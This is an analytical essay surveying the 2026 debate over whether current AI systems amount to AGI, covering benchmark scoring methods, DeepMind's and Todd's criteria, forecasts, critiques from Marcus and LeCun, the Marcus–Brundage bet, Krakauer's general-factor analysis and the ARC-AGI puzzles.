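Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth, on a scale where full marks are 1, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%, but this depends heavily on the replacement value. In the example of nine perfect abilities and one absent one, a millionth raises the score from 0% to 25%, and a thousandth would raise it to 50%. Fourati's recommended score averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. It is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

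Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, and Fourati notes as support that 24% is much closer to these results than the arithmetic mean is. This is weak evidence because the share of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, so there is no reason to expect it to match a score for general intelligence.

The geometric mean also gives the wrong answer for some people. A profoundly deaf person who communicates in sign language might score zero for auditory processing and therefore zero overall, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. A missing ability matters to the extent that other abilities depend on it. A worker can't learn a job without memory, but can do most intellectual work without a sense of rhythm. Neither formula accounts for these dependencies, so the full profile is more useful than either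 total.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI lack good comparisons with people. Their March 2026 framework lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Unlike the ten-ability score, the framework does not list mathematics, reading or speed separately. Speed is instead measured alongside every faculty.

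The framework compares a system with people in three steps:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, in different formats. They keep the tasks private so that no developer can train on them, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results.
2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least completed secondary school.
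3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its profile.

Deciding which tools to allow in a test is difficult. If a model can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues would at least give the human participants the same tools.

According to the framework, a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings. Most people would fall short in at least one faculty, because half the sample is below the median in any given faculty and different people have different weak spots. Chen and his co-authors want machines to face the same standard as individual people, so they could reasonably object to using above-median scores in all ten as the threshold for AGI.

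The framework is a careful plan for measuring the distance to AGI, but it has not yet produced a score for a real system, so it does not show how far away AGI is. The three profiles in the paper are of invented systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and they say researchers still need to establish how much a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

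### Todd's argument

Benjamin Todd states this view most directly in *Do we already have AGI?*, written when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current. Todd accepts that generality and capability are both matters of degree, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. He draws the line at human level because of what might happen beyond it. A system that can do only some of a person's work is a tool that makes that person more productive, while one that can do almost all of it is more like an additional worker. Large numbers of such workers could bring explosive economic growth or leave humans without power.

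Todd also thinks the comparison should be with skilled people, since employers don't fill jobs with people chosen at random. This is a higher standard than Burnell and colleagues' sample of adults sets. He concludes that the models meet none of the four definitions he checks: Google DeepMind's 2023 standard of matching the median skilled adult, the ten-ability score, OpenAI's economic definition, and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's requirement that AI be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

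Todd readily grants the models' strengths. They recalled more information than any human, did coding tasks that take several hours at an expert level, and answered hard scientific questions with known answers. But he judged them worse than almost all humans at several other things:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom
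- visual navigation, including simple tasks on the web and piloting a drone
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, for example when running a vending machine
- learning from more than about a week's experience, and knowing how confident to be

He added that they were weaker than human experts at original research and at leading a company.

The point about research is out of date in mathematics, where AI systems have since proved conjectures that experts had failed to prove for decades. The point about the web is partly out of date. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That performance is hard to call worse than almost everyone's, but a model that fails more than a quarter of its tasks still needs someone to check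 its work. Astra scored lower, at 41.4%, on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow.

Todd also mentioned that models couldn't beat children at Pokémon. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the suggestion that models can't handle unfamiliar games, but the benchmark's games are much shorter than Pokémon, which takes days. Todd's points about long projects and lasting learning have held up better, and tests done in a single sitting can't settle them.

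Some people reply to Todd that the models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and only need better software around them. Todd answers that some of the gaps are in the models' basic skills, and that if nobody has built the software, nobody has AGI yet. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results give some support to the argument about software. Astra did far better in OpenAI's harness than in the standard one because, as ARC Prize explains, OpenAI's harness preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, while the standard one kept only the notes it wrote. Much of the apparent gap in ability was therefore due to missing software, which OpenAI had already built. That doesn't show that software can supply all the other abilities on Todd's list, such as learning over months.

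A reader of Todd's post objects to using human ability as a standard because it varies so much with time and tools. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with a computer algebra program. This is a good reason to state the conditions of a comparison, as Burnell and colleagues do. People and machines can still be compared, since an employer choosing between them would let the person use a computer.

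Todd would rather people talked about more specific milestones than AGI. He thinks there is about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research and development will exist before 2029, and that fully general AI could follow soon after. He also finds that a simple extrapolation of revenue points to AI that can do a wide range of jobs by 2030.

### Forecasts

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. This has probably turned out right, though nobody has published the scores that would confirm it. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems.

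Hassabis nevertheless expects AGI soon, and his forecast has moved quickly. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it might arrive around 2030 or sooner. By October he was saying two to three years (2028 or 2029). Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) cautions that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to get governments and the public to take the technology seriously, so his forecasts may be meant partly to persuade.

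By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on knowledge from before 1912 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a very different standard, since almost no one with the usual range of human cognitive abilities could have discovered general relativity.

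Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar forecast in January 2025. Free Press Journal quotes him as predicting that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. Before Astra's release, Greg Brockman said of AGI that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He expected it within a couple of years and thought it would still be uneven, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This is an easier standard than Hassabis's because it leaves out intellectual work done without a computer.

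ARC Prize, the foundation behind François Chollet's puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In spring 2026, when top models scored below 1% on its ARC-AGI-3 test, Chollet said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By early September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% and Astra 62.7%. Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast for AGI forward, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports. The revision carries some weight because he had said in advance what would count as progress. But, as ARC Prize acknowledges, its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

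Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive concerns the gap between clean and messy work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists this gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. A single invention could close much of it if models fail at messy work because they lack one or two abilities, such as lasting memory. But if each kind of messy work needs its own training, progress on clean tests is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

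Researchers as a group were more sceptical than the heads of AI companies, at least in 2025. That March, 76% of 475 AI researchers in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI, according to Voss (2026) in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. The question was about the method, not the date, so "unlikely" could have been the answer both of someone who thinks the whole approach is a mistake and of someone who thinks models only need a new kind of memory and expects AGI within a few years.

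## The case that today's systems are not close

Some sceptics think the trouble with today's systems lies in how they produce answers, even correct ones. If so, developers could add every missing ability, one by one, and the resulting system could still fail on unfamiliar problems. Developers can hope to fix the trouble this way if it is only a handful of missing abilities.

In a February 2026 reply to Chen's group, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural researcher Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus take this view. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that it kept this meaning for years, until some people began to equate it with high benchmark scores or with the share of paid work a machine could do. They argue that Chen's claim succeeds only because the term has become weaker.

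They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard. That definition requires breadth, which supports the demand for wider tests. But like Chen's standard, it measures an agent only by its results, so it gives less support to their complaint about how models work.

They object that each benchmark isolates a narrow skill and removes the context in which people would use it. Developers with a lot of money at stake also train on the tests, or on synthetic data that closely resembles them. The essay adds economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. His estimate is a forecast made before the agents of 2026. Firms can also take years to reorganise around a new tool, so low returns so far don't rule out high ability.

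### Pigeons and news sites

In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons then sorted pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this success doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning outside the task, and that a model's answers matching a person's doesn't imply them either.

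Herrnstein and Loveland were willing to credit pigeons with a concept, and titled their paper "Complex visual concept in the pigeon". If we doubt that a pigeon understands what a person is, that is largely because of everything else pigeons can't do. The example is a good reason to test a system on many different things before crediting it with understanding, but a weaker reason to discount behaviour altogether.

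The other illustration comes from *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. The researchers gave three models from 2024 the homepage text of 2,302 news sites. Each model had to label each site reliable or unreliable and list the keywords behind its decision. The researchers compared the labels with ratings by NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check, whose staff assess news outlets against written criteria.

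The models flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but they did worse on less clear-cut cases. GPT-4o mini labelled 33% of NewsGuard's reliable sites as unreliable, along with 75% of the sites that Media Bias Fact Check gives a medium rating. All three models mislabelled reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The words they listed as decisive for unreliable sites included "trump" and "deep state", while "local news" counted in a site's favour.

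This looks like judging by vocabulary, but a person who saw only the homepage might have relied on similar cues. NewsGuard's staff also consider things like correction policies, which a homepage may not reveal.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues put more weight on a later comparison, in which people and models judged sources under identical conditions. When evidence was mixed or thin, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict. The models tended to give confident verdicts even when given text that described the evidence as uncertain. The essay calls this "epistemia", in which producing plausible text replaces weighing evidence. This comparison is stronger evidence because people and models had the same information, but it is still a finding about behaviour, and researchers can check whether newer models do better.

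Eryk Salvaggio makes a related criticism in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). Salvaggio traces Chen's claim to functionalism, roughly the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. But many functionalists also care about the steps between question and answer, so they could accept that two systems with the same output differ in intelligence. The argument would then depend on what those steps are in a trained network.

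### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped invent the neural networks behind much of modern image recognition, also considers language models a dead end because of what they learn from. He left Meta to build an alternative at his company AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard. He pointed out that no robot can do a job without training and that no company has built a level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. According to a Chinese report of the speech, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he thinks that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most information about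 the real world is much less predictable. He wants AI to learn "world models", which capture physical regularities and cause and effect, so that a system can predict the effects of its actions.

LeCun supports this with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported on 30 November 2026:

- A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100.
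- A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries two megabytes a second, about 115 terabytes reach the brain.

A four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data by sight alone as the largest language models' training text contains. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Two glimpses of the same wall a second apart are almost identical, while text contains information that a person has already processed. Children who are blind from birth also grow up generally intelligent without those 115 terabytes of visual data. Hearing, touch and the chance to act on things may make up for the loss. That would fit LeCun's broader view, but it would also mean that the volume of visual data isn't what matters. The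 leading systems also don't learn from "text alone", since they take in images and practise by acting in software.

The robots are better evidence, though someone who defines AGI by cognitive tasks can say that driving and housework don't count. LeCun would answer that the machines are clumsy because they model cause and effect poorly, which should limit them in other tasks too. The recent successes in mathematics don't count much against his view, because he thinks mathematics is the kind of task that suits language models.

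LeCun also doesn't think AGI is a sensible target. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, proposes judging AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. It counters Chen's reliance on language with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. A language model that could run a robot through that test in many unfamiliar kitchens would be strong evidence against LeCun's view.

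### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet based on a different set of tests with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the bet doesn't test LeCun's argument.

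They describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The last column is an estimate from the evidence discussed below.

| Task | Level | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes, motives and plot twists | Ordinary adult | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Probably close |
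| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Looks nearly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Probably close |
| Write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines for a non-expert | Expert | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Best humans | Looks unmet |
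| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best humans | Looks unmet |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Best humans | Arguably met |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Best humans | Looks met |

The clearest successes are in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the version for the proof checker Lean from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The bet's amended terms for the last task require 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas, so the judges could still demand a trial, but it would be surprising if AI that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis failed it.

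The same proof is the best candidate for the discovery task. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but few results rank higher. The judges would have to decide whether it is "paradigm-shifting" and whether Alpöge's part was small enough, since the bet allows little or no human involvement. OpenAI's solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems may better meet that limit, as they took about three hours of computing per question on average, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reports that shortly before the Riemann proof, 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, so many insiders thought it had not happened yet.

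The main evidence on video games is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average. These games are new to the model but small. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Astra can also finish *Portal* in a few hours. *Portal* is a full commercial game, but it came out in 2007 and many guides to it are available online.

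The main obstacle to the obituaries is that models invent facts. OpenAI reported that Astra hallucinated at a rate of 4.2% in the company's own tests, down from 12.2% for its predecessor. OpenAI briefly changed the 4.2% figure to 2.0%, then restored it. Artificial Analysis, which apparently measures something different, found a fall from 92% to 51%. If 4.2% of its statements were false, a 50-statement obituary would contain about two errors. A model that looks up its sources should do better, but the bet also requires prose as good as *The New York Times*'s, which would be hard for an ordinary adult to write.

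For legal briefs, Live Science quotes praise for Astra from an executive at Harvey, which develops legal AI. The praise appeared in OpenAI's own announcement and concerns how Astra weighs documents, which doesn't guarantee that it won't invent cases. But it is easy to automate checking that a cited case exists, so AI systems may soon be able to write briefs without invented cases.

Models now write enormous amounts of code, but the bet requires it to be free of bugs, and few human programmers could promise 10,000 lines without one. A study summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that human review took up the time that coding agents saved, which suggests that people don't yet trust the code unchecked.

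Films and novels are harder to assess. GPT-5 already read very well but struggled with video. Live Science also reports that Astra was worse than its predecessor at reasoning across long documents, which matters for novels. On books and screenplays, Mowshowitz, who is otherwise quick to credit AI with breakthroughs, wrote in late November that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing.

If AI systems still can't do either of those writing tasks, Brundage needs them to do all eight of the others, including the ones on films and obituaries, to win the bet.

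A reader of the bet objected, as Forrester did, that it requires more than AGI, since few people could produce the prize-calibre books, screenplays and discoveries. The arithmetic supports this, because three of the ten tasks require such work, so eight successes must include at least one feat worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. An ordinary adult would manage four tasks at best, and probably no living person could do eight. So a win for Brundage would be good evidence of generality, but a win for Marcus would be little evidence about whether AI matches people in general.

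A mutually agreed panel with broad discretion will decide. It may count a task that nobody has attempted if it judges that the task could be done with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The systems may be somewhat tailored to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

### Marcus on Astra, and the charge of retreat

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes on the rules and controls. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the model's release, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds explicit, symbolic models of the world. But he said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten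 tasks.

A few days later Marcus answered Huang, writing that announcing AGI without defining it confuses the debate, and that Astra still does not meet the conventional definitions despite its progress in areas such as programming, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Both of his statements came before the mathematical results of October and November, so his count of zero is probably out of date.

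Astra's success fits Marcus's argument that capable AI would need symbolic models. He also argued that language models wouldn't lead to capable AI. If ordinary training taught a language model to build symbolic models for itself, that counts against this second claim, but as Marcus complains, OpenAI hasn't disclosed much about how Astra works.

For years, people have accused Marcus of retreating. In the days of GPT-3, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that new versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that newer versions were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. That reply, however, would fit almost any amount of progress. If every repaired flaw counts as superficial and the next one counts as evidence of the real problem,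 the theory predicts only that critics will always find another flaw.

Some of Marcus's claims could more easily be proved wrong. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes an October 2025 keynote in which he said that the trend of getting smarter models from more data and computing had already begun to fade. Progress since then has been fast, and anyone who took him to mean that AI would stall was badly wrong. He can still credit new methods rather than scale, which may be true but is hard to check from outside the companies. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, he wrote in *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that he would have been impressed by a system that went a week without users finding "boatloads" of ridiculous errors.

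The bet is his best answer to the charge because he wrote down the tasks and the deadline in advance. Apart from a few clarifications, he can't replace the tasks with harder ones when a system succeeds.

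## The case that the question has no definite answer

Marcus and Brundage had to specify ten tasks, a deadline and rules for a panel of judges before they could bet on AGI. Some critics think "Is it AGI?" has no answer until somebody supplies such details. On this view, different details give different answers, so researchers have no single fact to discover.

### The missing comparison group

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the most formal version of the argument. The phrase "human-level" does not specify which people to compare a machine with, and people differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools. It also does not specify which tasks to include, how much each one counts, or how much time, computing power and outside help each side may use. Majumdar considers a claim of AGI that leaves these things open to be undefined, not false.

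Majumdar thinks choosing a reference human wouldn't make the phrase precise enough, because people aren't strictly general either. They are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at things like large-scale arithmetic. "Able to solve any problem" is no better as a definition, because there are well-defined problems that no program can solve, such as working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop. If we exclude such problems, the definition depends on which problems we keep.

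Majumdar therefore writes the claim with its blanks showing:

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

- A is the system.
- 𝒯 is the set of tasks, each with its own scoring rule.
- μ is the task distribution, which gives the probability that each task comes up and so determines how much it counts.
- Π is the system's expected score on a task.
- B is the budget of computing, memory, practice, time and calls to outside tools.

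Even with these filled in, a tester can summarise the scores in different ways, such as the average or the highest score that the system reaches on all but a tolerated share of the tasks. Suppose a system gets full marks on 94% of tasks and zero on the rest. Its average is 94%. By the second measure, it scores 100% if the tester tolerates failure on 10% of the tasks, and 0% if the tester tolerates only 5%.

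Majumdar also argues that a system can count as AGI for one set of tasks and lose that status after an arbitrarily small change to the set. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. If it means giving 1% of the weight to different tasks, the system's average score can drop by at most one percentage point, so only a system within a point of the threshold could lose its status. If it means changing every task slightly, for example by rewording every question, a system could drop from a perfect score to zero. That would be a serious defect, but only experiments can show whether a particular system has it.

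Another argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. The theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Majumdar concludes that no procedure, including one that a system runs on itself, can infallibly certify AGI. But this only rules out a method that works for every system. A tester can still give one system a random sample of tasks and estimate its success rate with a known margin of error.

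The argument about comparison groups holds for loose claims such as Huang's. It is less of a problem for Burnell and colleagues, whose question has a definite answer because they specify a sample of adults and give the adults and the machine the same tasks and tools. Todd would compare the machine with skilled workers, so he could get a different answer for the same machine.

### The general factor in test scores

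Krakauer starts from the pattern at the top of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed a single underlying quantity, *g*, to explain it. Psychologists still disagree about whether the pattern has a single cause in the mind, since scores could also correlate because the tests draw on overlapping skills.

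Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI, with 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Extracting a general factor takes five steps:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. More than half the cells were empty, so Krakauer's main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all of five benchmarks. These covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.
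2. Rescale each column so that all the benchmarks have the same average and spread.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
4. Find the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model, keeping the squares of the weights equal to 1 in total. This sum is the general factor, which Krakauer calls G.
5. Divide the variance of G by the total variance of the five benchmarks. Each rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total is 5. G's variance was 4.5, or 90%.

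For two benchmarks with a positive correlation r, the share is (1 + r) / 2. A correlation of 0.8 gives 90%, and uncorrelated benchmarks give 50%, the lowest possible share.

In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, so 90% looks remarkable. Much of it has a dull explanation, which is that newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the share fell to 77%. Comparing only models from the same period also removes most of the trend:

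| Models released | Share of variance, five benchmarks | Share of variance, four benchmarks (no advanced science) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (7 models) | 92% (8 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 77% (7 models) | 80% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | Not calculated | 64% (4 models) |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all used larger networks and more data, so abilities rose together. Then they began to specialise, for example in long chains of reasoning, programming or tool use.

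This is plausible, but seven models per period is very few, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. The first factor passes a test against randomly shuffled scores, while a second factor never does. Scores on the easier benchmarks were also approaching the maximum. Once most models are near it, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers the correlations even without specialisation.

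Krakauer also removed G from the scores and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But most of the negative correlation follows from the arithmetic of removing G. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in G, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not there is a trade-off.

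A larger problem is that a general factor describes differences within a group and doesn't measure how able the group is. If every model answered every question correctly, their scores wouldn't vary and there would be no G, while a group of weak chatbots could have a very strong G. The fall in G therefore doesn't show that models are moving away from AGI, which depends on how they compare with people.

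Krakauer prefers to talk about the dimensions of intelligence rather than one quantity. On a measure that runs from 1 (a single factor explains all the variance) to 5 (the variance is spread evenly), the effective number of dimensions rose from 1.19 to 1.62 between the first two periods. Because 1.62 is still fairly close to 1, a single number summarised the differences among 2024's models quite well, but Chen and Hendrycks are not arguing about that number.

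### Many tests, none of them agreed

A week after GPT-6 Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared the model with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. It found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The tests included Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, the Marcus–Brundage tasks, Atari games, the length of the jobs an agent can finish, and the crash rates of driverless cars.

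These tests don't measure the same thing. A driverless car can have fewer crashes than human drivers and be useless at everything else. The Lovelace Test, also on the list, requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain through its design. This was a demanding standard for hand-written programs, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI in Tom's Hardware as "grown, more than designed", and nobody can fully trace how even a weak network arrives at its output. As a result, many systems that no one would call generally intelligent might pass the test.

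Much of the evidence isn't about Astra either. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society refers to results from earlier GPT models. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the comparison separates direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which no comparable test was found. The lack of a test doesn't show that Astra lacks an ability, and the society concluded only that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI.

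It also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Days after the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had generated it, and Astra put it into a form a computer could check. The work is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the solution itself.

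Toby Walsh, an AI researcher interviewed in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, thinks there may never be a single test for AGI. Brockman acknowledged in an interview that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI once imagined hadn't come. This disagreement doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived, because people who draw the line in different places will keep disagreeing about a system that has crossed only some of the lines. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) does treat the disagreement as proof, on the grounds that a system that had really crossed the line would end it.

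### What the word was worth

For several years, a great deal of money depended on this undefined event. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI, which the agreement defined in the words of OpenAI's charter. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare that AGI had arrived and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

The companies weakened the clause in October 2025, when Microsoft secured its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and removed it in April 2026. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), there is no longer an independent panel to declare AGI, and OpenAI has no duty to announce it. The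 companies replaced a term that was hard to apply with fixed dates. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its models can do.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have involved a similar condition. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that $35 billion of it would depend on a stock-market listing or an AGI milestone. Reuters couldn't confirm the report. Amazon's later filing, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), mentions a listing or "specified milestones" but not AGI. TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* reports that Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, so the condition no longer matters. The payment doesn't show that OpenAI reached a milestone, because Amazon was free to buy the shares early.

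By September, then, Brockman could welcome everyone to the AGI era without affecting the Microsoft deal. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he said the term was no longer tied to the deal and had become more of a mission-level, almost spiritual idea.

The term "AGI" still helps to sell things, and sellers can use it very loosely. The consultancy Forrester calls Astra "competent AGI", a stage at which a system works within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could easily meet that description and still fall far short of the economic test in OpenAI's charter.

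### Clear cases of a vague term

The term is still meaningful. "Tall" also needs a comparison group and has no exact threshold, yet a man of 2.1 metres is tall by any ordinary standard. A vague word has clear cases wherever every reasonable way of making it precise gives the same answer. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, while a machine that learned every cognitive task faster than the best human experts, and then did it better and more cheaply, clearly would be, almost regardless of how one filled in Majumdar's blanks.

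Today's systems are a borderline case. They prove theorems that generations of mathematicians tried and failed to prove, but they have serious trouble with lasting memory. "AGI" is harder to apply than "tall" because height is one measurement and AGI combines many. Asking whether these systems are AGI is more like asking which of two cities is bigger when one has more people and the other covers more land. If someone knows both figures and still asks which city is really bigger, no further fact about the cities will answer the question.

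Many questions about AI systems have answers even if we drop the term AGI. Diario TI suggests asking which tasks a system can do, how reliably, under what conditions and with how much human help. One can also ask whether it can learn a job it has never seen, keep a project going for months, or recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Even if everyone agreed that an agent was AGI, a hospital that wanted it to schedule operations would still need to know how often it double-books a surgeon and whether anyone would notice in time.

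## Whether the systems can learn unfamiliar tasks

Testing whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task is hard because its developer may have trained it on something similar. The three ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to avoid this problem. François Chollet published the first in 2019, and his foundation, ARC Prize, now runs all three. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions to other puzzles shouldn't help. None of the puzzles requires language or facts about the world.

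### Grid puzzles

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share. The player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second. The player then does the same to a new grid and has two attempts to get it right. A model receives the grids as numbers, one for each of ten colours. A pair from an easy puzzle might look like this, where 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

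```
before        after
0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0     0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0     0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0     0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
```

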